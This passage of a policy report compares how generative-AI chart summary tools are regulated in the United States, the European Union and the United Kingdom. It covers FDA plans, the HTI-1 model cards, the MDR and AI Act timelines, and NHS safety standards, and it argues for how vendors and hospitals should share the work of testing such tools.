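Many tools that patients use still face little regulation. FDA has policies of not enforcing its rules for some low-risk apps, and MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots don't currently fall under its oversight. A patient who pastes a discharge letter into a general chatbot may therefore get advice from a less regulated product than one built for that purpose. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she considers commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. Software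 that drafts a plain-language letter for a clinician to review before sending is easier to treat as a tool for the clinician.

### FDA's plans for generative AI

In August 2026 FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that it is not guidance and changes no policy. It would rate risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the discussion paper doesn't settle which functions count as devices, which is the main uncertainty for makers of summary tools.

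The manufacturer of a device would have to evaluate the finished product, even if another company supplied the language model. The model's developer could voluntarily give FDA confidential information about the model. FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Covington expects formal policy could take months or years.

The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices that use AI, but none that use generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told the site that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig," so most companies are keeping to functions that don't trigger the device rules.

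### Disclosing how a tool was built

A separate American rule, HTI-1, covers some software that FDA doesn't regulate. It was issued by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies record systems, and has required more openness about decision-support tools since the end of 2024. Healthcare Dive reported that users should be able to see a tool's value, proper use and known risks, and how the developer maintains it. These disclosures are often called "model cards".

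The duty applies to predictive tools, including AI, that developers supply as part of certified record software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). It could cover an AI feature from Epic, but probably not a tool that a hospital builds itself. Whether a summary counts as "predictive" is debatable, although the rule's definition includes software that learns from data and produces an analysis.

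ONC has proposed to drop the model cards. Its proposed rule, HTI-5, described in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven, including the one on decision support. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, the agency's reasons are a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The existing duties remain unless a final rule removes them.

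A model card describes the model, so a hospital can't learn from it that its own data feed is missing pathology results. But without model cards, hospitals that have no data scientists would lose one of the few standard ways to learn how a vendor tested its product.

### Device law and the AI Act in the European Union

EU device law has no equivalent of the American exemption. Guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group does not count software as a medical device if it only stores or transmits records or performs simple searches. Software that creates new information for diagnosing or treating a patient is a device, and an AI summary tool sold for that purpose probably qualifies. A vendor that advertises its summaries as helping doctors make better decisions would struggle to argue that they are only documentation.

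Under Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in risk class IIa or higher, and in class III if those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm. For class IIa and above, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the product before sale. The maker must have clinical evidence and keep monitoring the product afterwards. A hospital that builds a device for its own use can avoid the notified body if it meets certain conditions, such as justifying why no product on the market would meet its needs. It must still meet the basic safety requirements, which matters for projects like the Brussels assistant.

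The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes medical devices that need a notified body's assessment. Makers must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the product so that people can oversee it. Hospitals must assign trained staff to oversee it, and under the Act those staff should understand the danger of automation bias.

These duties do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported in July that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, was in force. According to the European Parliament, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices. The date for medical devices had been 2 August 2027.

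Lawmakers considered moving medical devices out of the main high-risk framework but rejected the idea, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains. The trade association MedTech Europe had asked for the delay, and its *AI Digital Health Newsletter* notes that members still face parallel requirements under both laws. A separate Commission proposal would also take medical devices out of the framework, according to DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape*, written while the Omnibus was still under negotiation.

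High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. For a summary tool, replacing the language model could plausibly count as such a change, so a vendor that switches to a better model may lose the exemption.

### The United Kingdom

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also regulates software with a medical purpose as a device, but it has not finished adapting its rules to generative AI. At a Boston conference in October 2026, British and American regulators discussed their continuing work on more suitable frameworks, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

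NHS England's April 2025 guidance on ambient documentation tools says that software that only transcribes is unlikely to be a medical device, but software that summarises with generative AI is likely to be one and would need at least class I registration with the MHRA. The guidance was not written for chart summaries, but a tool that condenses years of notes does at least as much processing as one that condenses a single conversation.

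Class I status is easy to obtain, because the maker normally declares its own product compliant. NHS England's clinical safety standards add requirements. DCB0129 requires the maker to identify hazards, reduce them and document the evidence in a safety case. DCB0160 requires the hospital to do the same for its own installation, so the hospital can't rely on the maker's documents alone.

### One product in three systems

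Suppose a company sells a chart assistant that writes a cited summary before a planned clinic visit, ranks treatment options, reads chest X-rays and sends advice directly to patients. The table shows how the law would probably apply to each function.

| Function | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited summary for a clinician | Not a device | Device, class IIa or higher | Device, at least class I |
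| Ranked treatments for a clinician | Not a device if the clinician can check the basis | Device, class IIa or higher | Device, class depends on its claims |
| Reading of a chest X-ray | Device | Device, class IIa or higher | Device, probably class IIa or higher |
| Advice sent directly to a patient | Device, though FDA may not enforce the rules | Device, class IIa or higher | Device, class depends on its claims |

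The company could sell the summary in the United States without filing anything with the FDA. In the EU it would first need a certificate from a notified body, and the AI Act's high-risk duties would apply from August 2028. In England it would need to register the device and write a safety case, and each hospital would need its own safety case.

Adding the X-ray reader would change the product's legal position in the United States most. The FDA looks at each function of a product separately, so the summary could stay exempt while the X-ray reader needed authorisation. The company's easiest strategy would be to launch only the text functions in the United States.

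### Lighter rules or proof before sale

The FDA received more than 500 comments on its discussion paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and they gave conflicting advice. Business groups worry about delay, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that poorly judged rules could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. It also asks the FDA not to call exempt software a "device".

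There are good arguments for this position. A summary that omits some facts may be better than skimming the record for a few minutes. Proof about one version is also weak evidence about the next, so a long review before each update could leave patients with the older, less accurate model.

The main argument for requiring proof before sale is that the software can omit information, and clinicians find omissions hard to notice. The American exemption relies on a clinician being able to review the basis for a recommendation, but checking the cited notes doesn't reveal a bleed recorded in a note that the software never cited. The FDA recognises that automation bias can make people fail to act because nothing prompted them.

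For products exempt from the device rules, monitoring after sale is a weak substitute for proof before sale, because those rules don't require their makers to report injuries. If FDA accepted less proof in exchange for more monitoring, this would protect patients only where the monitoring was compulsory.

A sensible compromise would be to require vendors to prove that each major version works on a fixed set of charts with known omissions and conflicts, and to allow minor updates that pass the same test. Testing would take days rather than years. It would not catch every fault, but it would stop vendors from selling a summary tool without measuring what it leaves out.

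### Who has to test when no regulator does

The manufacturer of a regulated device must show that it is safe and effective. In the United States, no one has to prove this to the FDA before selling an exempt summary tool. A court may consider whether the hospital, the clinician or the vendor took reasonable care, but only after a patient has been harmed and sues.

Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that health care provider groups want developers to take more responsibility for their tools and told FDA that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. Owens agrees that vendors should make sure their products keep working, but told MedTech Dive that in her experience "that's not always happening". She also thinks hospitals should vet the tools and use them responsibly.

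In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI. It asks hospitals to set up AI governance, protect patients' data, assess risk and bias, monitor quality, report safety events confidentially and train staff. A hospital that follows it would catch many of the faults described in this report, but hospitals do not have to follow it to be accredited.

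Leaving all the testing to hospitals would waste a lot of work, because most of it would repeat the same test of the same software. More than 300 organisations use Epic's summaries. If each spent 200 hours fully comparing them with its own clinicians' summaries, the total would be 60,000 hours, or about 30 years of full-time work. At $120 an hour, testing each version of the software would cost $7.2 million.

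The vendor should run the large test for severe errors, because it controls the model and the prompt and can spread the cost over all its customers. The hospital still has to check its own data feed, its own patient groups and how its clinicians use the tool, which the vendor can't see. Until the law assigns these duties, the best place to assign them is the purchase contract. The contract should also give the hospital test results, notice of changes and the right to switch the tool off without penalty. Small hospitals have little power to negotiate such terms alone, so they would do better to buy together or adopt a larger system's contract.
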